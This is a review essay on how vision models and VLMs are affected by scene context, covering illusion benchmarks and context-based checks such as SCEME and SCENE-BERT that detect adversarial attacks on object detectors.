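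Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers on it might be circular, but the decline also appeared when the researchers took distances from separately pretrained networks, which reduces that concern. It did not appear in the same form when they used distances between word meanings. So the models are sensitive to how far apart their own visual categories are, which isn't the same as how odd a combination would seem to a person. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, which were more often scenes made by or for people than natural ones.

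Models could also sometimes identify an object's class from the background alone. With the object removed, six representative models still named its class correctly in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Bersch and colleagues traced errors inside one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many patches still favoured the correct class, but the summary vector moved away from it in the last layer. Reordering the candidate labels according to the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although this was measured on the same images used to develop the method. Most of the decline with distance occurred because few patches identified the object at all, which is harder to correct.

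Vision-language models also make more mistakes when an object's presence or absence is unexpected for the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 yes/no questions about photographs and changed the object each one asked about, keeping the photograph and the correct answer the same. For a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat?" with a question about a vehicle that was also present. For a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and neither was present. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and would be around 50 here for random answers. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to 60.79, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's fell from 98.00 to 58.33.

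Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the drop purely to the mismatch between object and scene because the images stayed the same. That conclusion is too strong, because the objects in the questions changed and the new ones may be harder to identify. A model might also mistake the cow for a sheep, which is a different error from expecting a sheep because the scene is rural. The results on their full benchmark of 2,000 questions about 1,000 images are less dramatic, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scoring 79.55 and GPT-5 scoring 78.61. Two detectors that accept any object name, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and OWLv2, scored about 72. The unexpected objects in the full benchmark come from the smaller objects in each picture, so these scores also partly reflect object size.

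People are also less accurate when an object appears in a scene that does not fit it. In the first experiment by Munneke and colleagues, people's accuracy fell at least as much as models' accuracy did in the study by Bersch and colleagues, although the pictures and tasks were different and people saw each picture only briefly. A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a machine uses context badly or differently from people.

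The drop causes a more practical problem for a check that compares an object with its scene. The check can't find a mismatch if the surroundings have already shifted the object's label towards something that fits, or if the detector missed the elephant and so produced no box to check.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

Illusions seem to offer a more direct way to compare models with people, but answers to the famous ones are hard to interpret because the figures and their explanations are all over the internet. In Adelson's checker shadow, a model that calls check B lighter may be taking the shadow into account as a person would, and one that calls the two greys equal may have measured them correctly. Either model could instead have recognised the figure and repeated what people write about it.

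Researchers can test whether a model is relying on its memory of an illusion by altering the picture so that it still resembles the illusion but no longer misleads the viewer. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, shows two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. If one line is drawn much longer than the other, a person sees at once that they differ, but a model that relies on memory will still call them equal.

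In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered pictures of ten well-known illusions, including the checker shadow, to make lookalikes that were not illusions. For example, he replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also made simple control pictures to confirm that the models could answer the basic question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised most of the real illusions, but they also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the models treated nearly all the lookalikes as illusions.

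The same three models even reported illusions in some of the plain controls, so close resemblance to a famous figure wasn't the only cause of their mistakes. The five weaker models made fewer mistakes of this kind, but they answered poorly on all types of picture. The study shows that the problem exists, but it used only ten illusions and its models date from 2024, so it provides little evidence about how common the problem is now.

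### Perceiving or recalling

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, turned the idea into a larger test called VI-Probe, which covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. Each original picture has altered versions in which the relevant property actually changes, at ten strengths. Every original and altered picture also has a control without the elements that cause the illusion, such as arrowheads. This design separates models that can't detect a difference from those that can but give the textbook answer anyway.

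They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines are the same and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. The accuracy of five of the 15 models was:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% |
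| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 88.97% | 30.34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% |

A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered illusions. GPT-5 came close to this, scoring 4.45% on the altered illusions. Flipping a coin for each question would score 25%, since both answers have to be right, so GPT-5's score is much too low to result from poor vision and random guessing. The average of the two illusion columns is about 47% or 48% for all five models, so a benchmark that reports only an average would miss the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

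Recall does not fully explain GPT-5's results. Even on the controls, which lack the misleading elements, it answered correctly on only about half of the altered pictures. Its accuracy on these controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, which is odd because larger differences should be easier to see. The controls are therefore a somewhat unreliable baseline.

Sun and colleagues summarise each model by dividing its drop on illusions by its drop on controls. They interpret GPT-5's ratio of 1.97 (87.27 / 44.31) as memory overriding the visual evidence, and Claude Opus 4.1's ratio of 1.01 as competition between memory and the visual evidence. The raw scores support the first interpretation well, but the second is more speculative because two drops can be about equal for many reasons.

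Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 percentage points on altered pictures and fell by 84.30 points on the originals. They take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference once the prompt suppresses its memory. But the same pattern would appear if the prompt only switched the model's usual answer from "same" to "different". Better vision should have raised accuracy on altered pictures without such a large drop on the originals.

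Adding alignment marks or measuring grids had roughly the opposite effect. Most models improved on the original pictures and got worse on the altered ones, as if the marks had made the textbook answer more likely. A test needs both kinds of picture to show whether an instruction or visual aid makes a model more accurate or only changes which answer it favors.

### Larger illusion benchmarks

Other recent benchmarks cover more kinds of picture but don't pair originals with altered versions. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.30%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 60.20%.

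When given the questions without the pictures, GPT-4 Turbo scored 39.61% overall, compared with 29.13% for random choice. On motion illusions, it scored 87.95%. People see movement in these pictures, but a still picture doesn't move, so a model can answer correctly from the question alone. The 94.87% that o4-mini scored in the same category is therefore weak evidence that it used the pictures.

Questions about the anomalies are harder to answer from general knowledge, because it leads to the wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.85% on them without the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44% with the pictures, and people scored 87.45%. A model that reports five fingers because hands normally have five will miss one of the more familiar signs of a generated picture.

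Prompting a model to reason step by step made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.01% without such a prompt, 54.86% with a simple one and 54.32% with detailed guidance. In the examples Hou and colleagues examined, the model usually misread the picture at the start, and the reasoning that followed justified the mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nearly 15 points on motion illusions with the simple prompt, but again this was because it reasoned that still images don't move.

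In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the role of memory by avoiding the classic drawings. Their benchmark, IllusionReasoning, contains 650 unedited photographs of real scenes that people misread because of shadows, perspective, overlapping objects or chance resemblances. It has more than 3,000 yes/no and open-ended questions about what is in the picture and why it is deceptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.39% and GPT-5.5 59.22%, mainly without extended reasoning. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200.

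These photographs are closer than drawings of arrows to what a machine vision system would encounter outside the laboratory. But Zhao and colleagues found them by searching the web for real-world optical illusions, so the models may have seen some of them in training, along with captions that explain the trick. The scores measure how often models describe deceptive photographs correctly. Without an altered version of each photograph for comparison, it is unclear whether a correct answer came from the picture or from memory. When a model is wrong, it could just as easily have failed to recognise an object as failed to work out the scene.

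### Removing the misleading surroundings

If an object's surroundings cause a model to answer wrongly, one remedy is to remove them before questioning the model. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, for a competition at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Their system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, came second with 90.48% accuracy on a test set of 630 original and altered pictures of seven types of illusion.

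The system first identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question, then edits the picture accordingly:

- For two patches of colour on different backgrounds, it crops out the patches and puts them side by side on neutral grey.
- For circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, it isolates the two targets, mirrors one and lays it over the other. If the sizes differ, a ring appears.
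- For a slanted line that passes behind a bar, it extends the visible part of the line across the bar.

The model then answers a question about the edited picture, such as whether there is a ring. The system runs the question five times and takes the majority answer.

The overall accuracy is the mean of 98.57% on the original pictures and 82.38% on the altered ones. The accuracy on altered pictures is more informative, because a model can get the originals right from memory. It is also far higher than the scores in VI-Probe, but the two tests use different pictures and scoring, and Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in VI-Probe.

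The editing's contribution is less clear. On the full test set, a baseline with simple editing and a simple prompt scored 56.67%. Better editing, with reference lines and highlighted regions, raised this to 73.10%. More specific prompts and the five votes then raised it to 90.48%. In a separate trial on a small sample, voting added 3.4 points, so the prompts probably accounted for most of the last increase. But the results table doesn't list the model used for each row, and the team used a different model, GLM-4.6V, in an earlier phase. If they changed models between rows, part of the improvement is due to that change.

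Zha and colleagues also compared methods that all used Claude Opus 4.6. The unaided model scored 62.75%, general sharpening and contrast enhancement raised this to 74.51%, and the full system reached 98.41%. They give the sample size as 63 pictures, but 62.75% isn't a possible score on that many. It would be 32 out of 51, while 98.41% would be 62 out of 63, so the methods may not have been tested on the same pictures.

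Some of the prompts also build in knowledge of the test. For the Müller-Lyer figure, where editing gave no significant benefit, the prompt includes an instruction to answer "not equal" only if the difference is dramatic. This rule suits pictures in which real differences are large but would fail on a picture with a small one.

Claude Opus 4.6 can evidently answer a simple visual question when someone has prepared the picture well. This doesn't mean that it can see through an illusion, just as a person who covers everything but the two checks hasn't seen through one. Somebody had to know which illusion was coming and which part of the picture was misleading. With the overlaid circles, the editing has also made the comparison, so the model only has to detect the result. The improvement also doesn't show why the model made errors on the unedited pictures. The surroundings may have affected its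 estimate of size or colour, or it may have responded to a famous figure it recognised. Removing the surroundings would help in both cases, because it removes their effect on the estimate and makes the figure harder to recognise.

### Does the human answer mean human-like use of context?

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) separated the two explanations differently, using newer models. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions in varied colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the misleading elements. For 13 of the illusions, reversing the misleading elements moves the effect to the other side. For example, if the arrowheads make the top line look longer in the normal Müller-Lyer figure, they make the bottom line look longer in the reversed one, though the lines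 are equal in both.

Watanabe showed each picture to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking off and on, and collected 460,800 answers. Some questions asked which line *is* longer, others asked which line *looks* longer, and some of the latter first stated that the lines were equal. Earlier studies had mostly ignored such differences in wording.

When asked about physical fact, Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku 5.5 gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with thinking. When asked about appearance, the models gave illusion answers again, even after the prompt had stated the truth. In that condition, Sonnet 5.5 with thinking gave the illusion answer 87% of the time, much as a person who has measured the checks still sees B as lighter.

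The wording "even so, which looks longer?" invites a model to pick a side, so Watanabe also calculated how often a model that picked a side picked the right one for the illusion:

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

A model that always prefers the top line gets 0.5, because the reversed pictures cancel its preference. Sonnet 5.5 with thinking scored 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) after the prompt stated the truth. It scored 1.00 on the checker shadow, so its answers changed to match when the shadow's effect moved. Haiku 5.5 without thinking scored only 0.55 overall and 0.53 on the checker shadow, so its frequent illusion answers depended little on where the misleading elements were.

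The control images suggest that models can also arrive at the human answer by recognising the figure. In the Kanizsa figure, notches cut into three discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the illusory triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. They made much the same mistake with the controls for three other figures, including two illusions that seem to shimmer or move. With the "rotating snakes", both models said that the control was rotating, which people don't see, but Sonnet 5.5 with thinking nearly always named the correct direction of apparent rotation in the real illusions. It had apparently used the details of the drawing as well as recognising the figure.

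Sixteen of the 25 illusions affected Sonnet 5.5 with thinking in a way that depended on the misleading elements. This is much better evidence of a response to context than a human-sounding answer to a famous picture, but it does not show that the model uses context as people do. Watanabe points out that the model may have learned how people describe such figures. For example, a model could learn from text about the Müller-Lyer illusion which arrowheads make a line look longer, then apply that rule to a new drawing by finding the arrowheads, without misjudging any lengths.

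The accurate answers about physical fact have a similar weakness, because the lines in the illusion pictures really were equal, which is also the textbook answer. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in controls without the misleading elements, where Sonnet 5.5 detected them almost perfectly. The study therefore doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 could detect a real difference with those elements present, the test GPT-5 failed in VI-Probe.

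Such pictures could also be used to measure the size of an illusion. An experimenter can lengthen the line that looks shorter until a person judges the two equal, and the added length shows how strongly the arrowheads affect that person's judgement. If a model's answers changed at a similar added length, across drawings with stronger and weaker arrowheads, a memorised rule about which line looks longer would not be enough to explain the result.

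## Checking objects against the rest of the scene

Object detectors use an object's surroundings when they label it, but they don't output how well the label fits those surroundings. A scene check compares the two. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, built two early scene checks, SCEME in 2020 and SCENE-BERT in 2021, for the detectors of that time. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still worth studying in detail because newer checks that ask a vision-language model whether an object belongs have trouble with many of the same scenes.

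### How SCEME works

SCEME works on top of the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector's parameters and training data and alters one object or one piece of background.

The check starts by turning the image into a graph. Each proposed region becomes a node, one extra node represents the whole scene, and every node has a link to every other. A region's node begins with the list of numbers, r, that Faster R-CNN would use to classify it. The nodes then pass messages to each other, so that each region's description comes to reflect four kinds of context:

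- Same object: several proposed regions usually cover one object, and their labels should agree.
- Other objects: some objects tend to occur together, at typical relative positions and sizes.
- Background: objects also tend to occur with certain kinds of background region.
- Whole scene: the collection of objects should suit the scene.

The network receives no information about which regions cover the same object or which are background. For each region, an attention mechanism compares its location, appearance and scale with those of every other region and gives each of the others a weight. The weighted sum of the other regions' features is the message to that region. The scene node provides a second message.

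A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, merges each message v into r. In its standard form, it computes:

candidate = tanh(W v + U (γ_r ⊙ r))

new r = γ_u ⊙ r + (1 − γ_u) ⊙ candidate

W and U are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates γ_r and γ_u are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the unit computes from r and v. The reset gate γ_r controls how much of the old description goes into the candidate, and the update gate γ_u controls how much of the old description the unit keeps. For example, if an entry of r is 2, the candidate is −1 and the update gate is 0.9, the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, so the message changes the entry only slightly.

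SCEME averages the two updated descriptions, one from each message, and uses the result to classify the region and adjust its box. Li and colleagues trained SCEME as an ordinary object detector and kept Faster R-CNN fixed. During training they randomly removed parts of r, which forced the network to rely more on context.

The attack check doesn't use SCEME's own labels. It uses what Li and colleagues call the context profile:

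x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

The profile consists of the region's original features plus the four gates, two for each message. So it describes the surroundings only indirectly, through how they changed the region's description.

The auto-encoder for each class is trained on the profiles of unaltered regions with that label. If an attack makes the detector label a bird as a boat, the bird's profile goes to the boat auto-encoder, which reproduces it badly. SCEME flags the region if the error is above a threshold. Background also has an auto-encoder, so a hidden object, which the detector has labeled as background, should give a large error too.

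### How much the surroundings add

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two public collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. COCO's pictures are more crowded, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. The attacks used either small pixel changes or stickers, which the researchers added to the image files instead of printing. Because some COCO classes have few examples, the researchers trained auto-encoders for only 11 of the 80 classes, plus background.

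The table gives the ROC-AUC on COCO. The baseline, feature squeezing, ignores context and compares a network's output before and after reducing the number of colours and smoothing the picture. The third column shows results for auto-encoders that received only r, without the gates.

| Attack | Feature squeezing | Region features only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, wrong category | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
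| Pixel changes, hidden object | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Pixel changes, invented object | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Stickers, wrong category | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Stickers, hidden object | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Stickers, invented object | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

The region's own features account for most of the performance. Adding the gates raised the AUC by 0.008 to 0.076, which is a larger improvement than it looks because the AUC was already high. For pixel changes that caused a wrong category, the chance that a random unaltered region looked more suspicious than a random altered one fell from 9.9% to 4.1%.

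The features probably do so well alone because an attack can push a bird's features far enough to get the label "boat" without making them resemble those of a typical boat. An auto-encoder trained on boats can detect that mismatch without any information about the scene. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate appearance from context because, as Li and colleagues point out, r already contains some information about the surroundings.

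On COCO images with only one object, SCEME's AUC was still between 0.853 and 0.993. It had no other objects to compare with, but it could still use the background and the agreement between regions covering the same object. That agreement seems to matter, since the AUC for detecting pixel changes that caused a wrong category rose from 0.896 with one to three proposed regions on the object to 0.988 with nine to twelve.

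Simple statistics about which labels occur together were much less useful. Li and colleagues tried a method that compared the labels in an image with these statistics. On COCO, it scored 0.605 for pixel changes and 0.546 for stickers, not far above chance. It also could not handle hidden or invented objects, because it had no co-occurrence statistics for background.

### Stop signs and the base rate

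For the stop sign that motivated the work, Li and colleagues took 1,000 altered signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified. They measured how many each method caught at a fixed false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Feature squeezing | Region features only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 5% | 3% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

Context helps most at the strictest setting, where it adds 21 percentage points, compared with only 2 at a false positive rate of 10%. The strictest setting matters most because a car meets far more unaltered signs than altered ones, and the AUC understates SCEME's advantage there.

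Even so, most flags would be wrong. Suppose that vandals have altered one sign in 10,000, a rate chosen purely for illustration. A million signs would then include 100 altered ones, of which SCEME would flag 54. It would also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 honest signs, or about 1,000. In the base-rate formula:

(0.0001 × 0.54) / (0.0001 × 0.54 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 5.1%

A flag multiplies the odds that a sign is altered by 540, but about 19 in 20 flags are still false. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0054%, or one false flag per 18,500 unaltered signs. With a looser threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1%, SCEME would catch 74 of the 100 altered signs, but fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

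This calculation is generous to SCEME, because it counts each sign as a single region and ignores false alarms elsewhere in the image.

The test was probably also easier than the example in the paper's introduction, where a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. COCO has no class for speed limit signs, and Li and colleagues tested only wrong labels for which they had an auto-encoder. Apart from stop signs, these were people, cars, chairs, dining tables, bowls and five kinds of animal. A stop sign labeled "giraffe" should be easier to catch than one labeled as another road sign. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of how well SCEME would protect a car from the attack in the introduction.

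### SCENE-BERT: predicting each object from the others

SCEME needs access to Faster R-CNN's internal features, so it can't work with a one-stage detector such as YOLO and has to be retrained whenever the detector changes. To avoid this, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses only the labels and boxes that the detector outputs.

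The SCENE-BERT check describes an image as a sentence. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each object into a word that combines the object's label with the number of the cell containing the centre of its bounding box. The 80 COCO classes and nine grid cells give 720 possible words. SCENE-BERT orders the words by cell number, so a kitchen might become "refrigerator-4, oven-5, sink-6, bowl-8".

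BERT is a type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. Yin and colleagues trained one on sentences made from the datasets' correct labels, with some of the words masked at random. To check an image, SCENE-BERT masks one object at a time and predicts it from the rest. The object's score is the confidence that the model gives to the word the detector reported, or zero if that word isn't among its predictions. The lowest score stands for the whole image:

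image score = min over i of P(word i | all the other words)

Taking the minimum makes sense because the attacker may have changed only one object, and an average would dilute it. Here is how the kitchen might score, with invented numbers:

| What the detector reports in cell 8 | Refrigerator | Oven | Sink | Object in cell 8 | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl (correct) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
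| Horse | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Cup | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Nothing, because an attack hid the bowl | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.24 | none | 0.24 |

With a threshold of 0.01, SCENE-BERT would flag only the horse. The horse also slightly lowers the kitchen appliances' scores because it makes a kitchen less likely. The cup passes because cups are common in kitchens. When the attack hides the bowl, the image score is higher than for the original picture because the least predictable word is missing.

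The results on COCO fit this pattern. For objects with a changed label, the AUC was 0.84 with Faster R-CNN and 0.86 with YOLO. For invented objects, it was 0.85 and 0.88. For hidden objects, it was 0.55 with both detectors, close to guessing. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO's images contain many objects, so removing one usually leaves the sentence consistent. On PASCAL VOC, where a missing object is a larger part of the scene, the AUC for hidden objects was 0.74.

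SCEME did far better than SCENE-BERT on hidden objects in PASCAL VOC, scoring 0.95 when Yin and colleagues converted its results to whole-image scores. SCEME examines the regions that the detector classified as background, whereas SCENE-BERT never receives an object that the detector misses. For wrong labels, SCEME scored 0.93 and SCENE-BERT 0.88, and for invented objects the two were about equal.

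Yin and colleagues also found attacks that only SCENE-BERT detected, including a bird labelled as a boat and a horse labelled as a dining table. They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders relied too much on how the objects looked. This is consistent with SCEME's own results, in which the gates made only a small difference. SCENE-BERT receives no pixels, so it can't make that mistake, but it also can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary detector error.

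The coarse grid improved detection. When Yin and colleagues ignored position and checked only the labels, the AUC fell for all three kinds of attack.

### Comparing overlapping patches

A check can also use the surroundings without information about which objects belong together. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) presents one for segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image as road, car, sky and so on. The model's label for a pixel depends on the pixels around it. An attacker designs the changes to work on the whole image, so they should have less effect when the model receives only a piece of it.

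The check picks two random patches of the image that overlap, runs the model on each patch separately, and compares the two sets of labels where the patches overlap. For each class i, it measures agreement as:

IoU_i = n_ii / (Σ_j n_ij + Σ_j n_ji − n_ii)

where n_ij is the number of pixels that the model labels i in the first patch and j in the second. The top line counts the pixels with label i in both patches, and the bottom line counts those with label i in at least one. The final measure is the average over the classes. Suppose that the overlap has 100 pixels. The model calls 75 of them road both times and 15 car both times, 5 change from road to car, and 5 change from car to road. The agreement is 75/85 for road and 15/25 for car, for an average of about 0.74. The check repeats this for K pairs of patches and flags the image if the mean is below a threshold taken from unaltered images.

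Xiao and colleagues altered street photographs so that a model's labels formed a picture of Hello Kitty or a block of one colour. Detection using a single pair of patches had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97 against one of their two attack methods, depending on the model and target picture. With five or more pairs, the AUC was about 1 against both methods.

They also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the check, and reported that detection remained nearly perfect. They credited the random choice of patches, which the attacker can't predict. A simpler check, which compared the labels before and after blurring the image, also had an AUC of about 1 at first, but this fell to 0 in some adaptive tests. These results are encouraging for the patch method, but its designers also designed the attacks. Their attacks also replaced the labels of the whole street. An attack on one parked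 car would probably disturb only the patches near it, and averaging over many pairs of patches could hide the change.

The patch check has different strengths from SCEME and SCENE-BERT. It doesn't flag a genuine elephant in a living room if the model labels the elephant consistently. But it has no basis for flagging a fake object that looks the same in every patch, such as a sign printed on a billboard.

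### Plausible fakes and honest oddities

SCENE-BERT missed attacks that made one object look to the system like another that also suited the scene, such as a bus mistaken for a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these attacks matter less, because an automated car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid hitting it. That is true of buses and cars, but mistaking one speed limit for another could be dangerous, even though both suit the same road. Someone who edits a photograph to deceive people has even more reason to make a plausible change.

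A check like SCENE-BERT needs more than one object in a scene, and Yin and colleagues excluded single-object images from their experiments. Their AUC figures therefore apply only to scenes with at least two objects. SCEME can handle a lone object, but it then relies more on appearance and background.

False alarms come from scenes that are unusual but genuine. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 real cases that had caused problems for automated vehicles. In most of them, nobody was trying to deceive the vehicle. The cases include a truck with graphics that resemble stop signs, a maintenance truck carrying traffic lights that are switched off, and a horse-drawn wagon on a public road.

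Whether a flag is a mistake in these cases depends on its purpose. If the detector reports a working traffic light on the back of a truck, a flag is useful even though there is no attacker. But if it correctly reports a horse-drawn wagon, a flag that means "somebody has tampered with this" is wrong. A scene check can't distinguish these cases by itself, because it measures only how unusual the combination is.

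An attack on one object can also make unaltered objects in the same image look suspicious. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an altered horse changed the context of a person in the picture, and SCEME flagged the person. They say this was rare. Such an error would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether to distrust the image, but it could mislead someone looking for the altered part.

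The SCEME and SCENE-BERT figures above are for attackers who ignored the context check. In *ADC*, a study from the same research group, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested attackers who took it into account. In most cases, these attacks fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the context checks more than 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that modelling context robustly was still an open problem. If SCEME caught only 20 of the 100 altered signs in the earlier calculation, with the same 1,000 false alarms, about 2% of its flags would be correct. This is only a rough indication of how much an informed attacker could weaken the check, because the figures come from different tests.

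### Language models as judges of a scene

SCENE-BERT learned what belongs together from the labels of one dataset. Large language models have learned much more about the world from text, so later researchers used them to judge what belongs together. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model monitored an automated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. One test involved a billboard with a stop sign in its picture. The simulated car obeyed false signs like this and stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway.

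A billboard with a stop sign printed on it tests the use of context more directly than the altered signs in SCEME's experiments. The printed sign looks like a stop sign, and the detector's label is in a sense correct, so only the surroundings show that drivers should ignore it.

A language model that works from a text description depends on the detector that produced the description. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that correct scene descriptions were necessary to overcome the detector's mistakes. The study also compared images directly using CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. This avoided the text description but produced false alarms on normal scenes that looked new.

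*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on CARLA images. One method asked GPT-4o, a VLM, whether anything was wrong. The other detected objects, computed an embedding for each, and compared these with stored embeddings from normal drives. After removing very small detections, it flagged objects whose embeddings were too far from any in the store. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the rounded rates.

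| Test | GPT-4o: recall, false positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Object embeddings: recall, false positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30%, 6% | 5 | 54%, 17% | 3.2 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12%, 3% | 4 | 17%, 11% | 1.5 |
| Strange objects on the road | 62%, 8% | 7.8 | 37%, 18% | 2.1 |
| Full dataset | 33%, 3% | 11 | 44%, 17% | 2.6 |

Ronecker and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to GPT-4o because its F1 score on the full dataset was 0.51, against GPT-4o's 0.47. But F1 depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. On a real road they are rare, and GPT-4o's flags would be correct more often than their method's because it raised far fewer false alarms. Neither method handled the billboard well. GPT-4o did well when an object was strange in itself, such as an elephant on the road, but often missed familiar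 objects in the wrong place.

These figures are a poor guide to current VLMs. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from November 2024, and the simulated pictures may have confused it. Loukas and colleagues used photographs of real cases, but before asking the language models, they ran a detector that accepts any phrase as an object name. Its list of phrases included descriptions of the anomalies themselves, such as "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". A check in a real car couldn't rely on such a list, because nobody can anticipate every anomaly. The study has only 12 cases and compares results qualitatively, so it is more useful as a collection of hard examples than as a measure of performance.

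### A large dataset of misplaced objects

Until recently, researchers had few pictures of out-of-place objects to train or test on. For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made 97,722 images, some with an object that fits the scene and some with one that doesn't. They took photographs from COCO, erased one object in each, and had an image generator fill the gap with an object from a randomly chosen class. Three large VLMs then judged whether the new object's location and size were reasonable and whether it belonged with the other objects in the scene. An object that failed any of these three criteria counted as out of context. The criteria are much like the position, size and probability rules that Biederman and colleagues tested on people in 1982.

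The VLMs all gave the same answer for 73,929 pictures. In a sample of 1,000 of these, human judges gave the same answer as the VLMs 95.1% of the time. That is a good result for labelling a dataset, but it excludes the 24% of pictures on which the VLMs disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones.

The large models are too slow for many uses, so Yang and colleagues trained three small VLMs to imitate one of them, with each small model learning a single rule. They tested the small models on the edited pictures and on 2,000 unedited COCO photographs, in which they assumed every object belonged.

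| Rule | Accuracy on edited pictures | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Honest objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 65.9% | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Location | 75.4% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Co-occurrence | 79.9% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

Before this training, the same small VLM had flagged about half of the honest objects for their size or location. The false positive rates are now much lower, but still far too high for a check that runs on every object. If breaking one rule is enough for a flag, the three models together would flag between 17% and 38% of honest objects, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

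Yang and colleagues found a more modest use for context. Existing forensic tools give each pixel a score P for how likely it is to be fake. Yang and colleagues asked a VLM which objects had an unreasonable size or location, and multiplied the scores inside those objects by five, up to a maximum of 1:

new score = min(5P, 1)

This improved the tools' maps of which pixels were fake, without retraining. The researchers left out the co-occurrence rule to avoid false alarms. If a picture contains only an apple and an inserted traffic light, the rule can show that the two don't go together but not which of them is fake.

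They argue that a mistake by the VLM does little harm because it only strengthens what the forensic tool has already found, but the harm depends on the pixel's original score. A score of 0.02 rises to 0.1 and remains unsuspicious, but a score of 0.12 rises to 0.6, above the usual threshold of 0.5. An unaltered object with faint signs of compression could therefore be wrongly flagged as manipulated.

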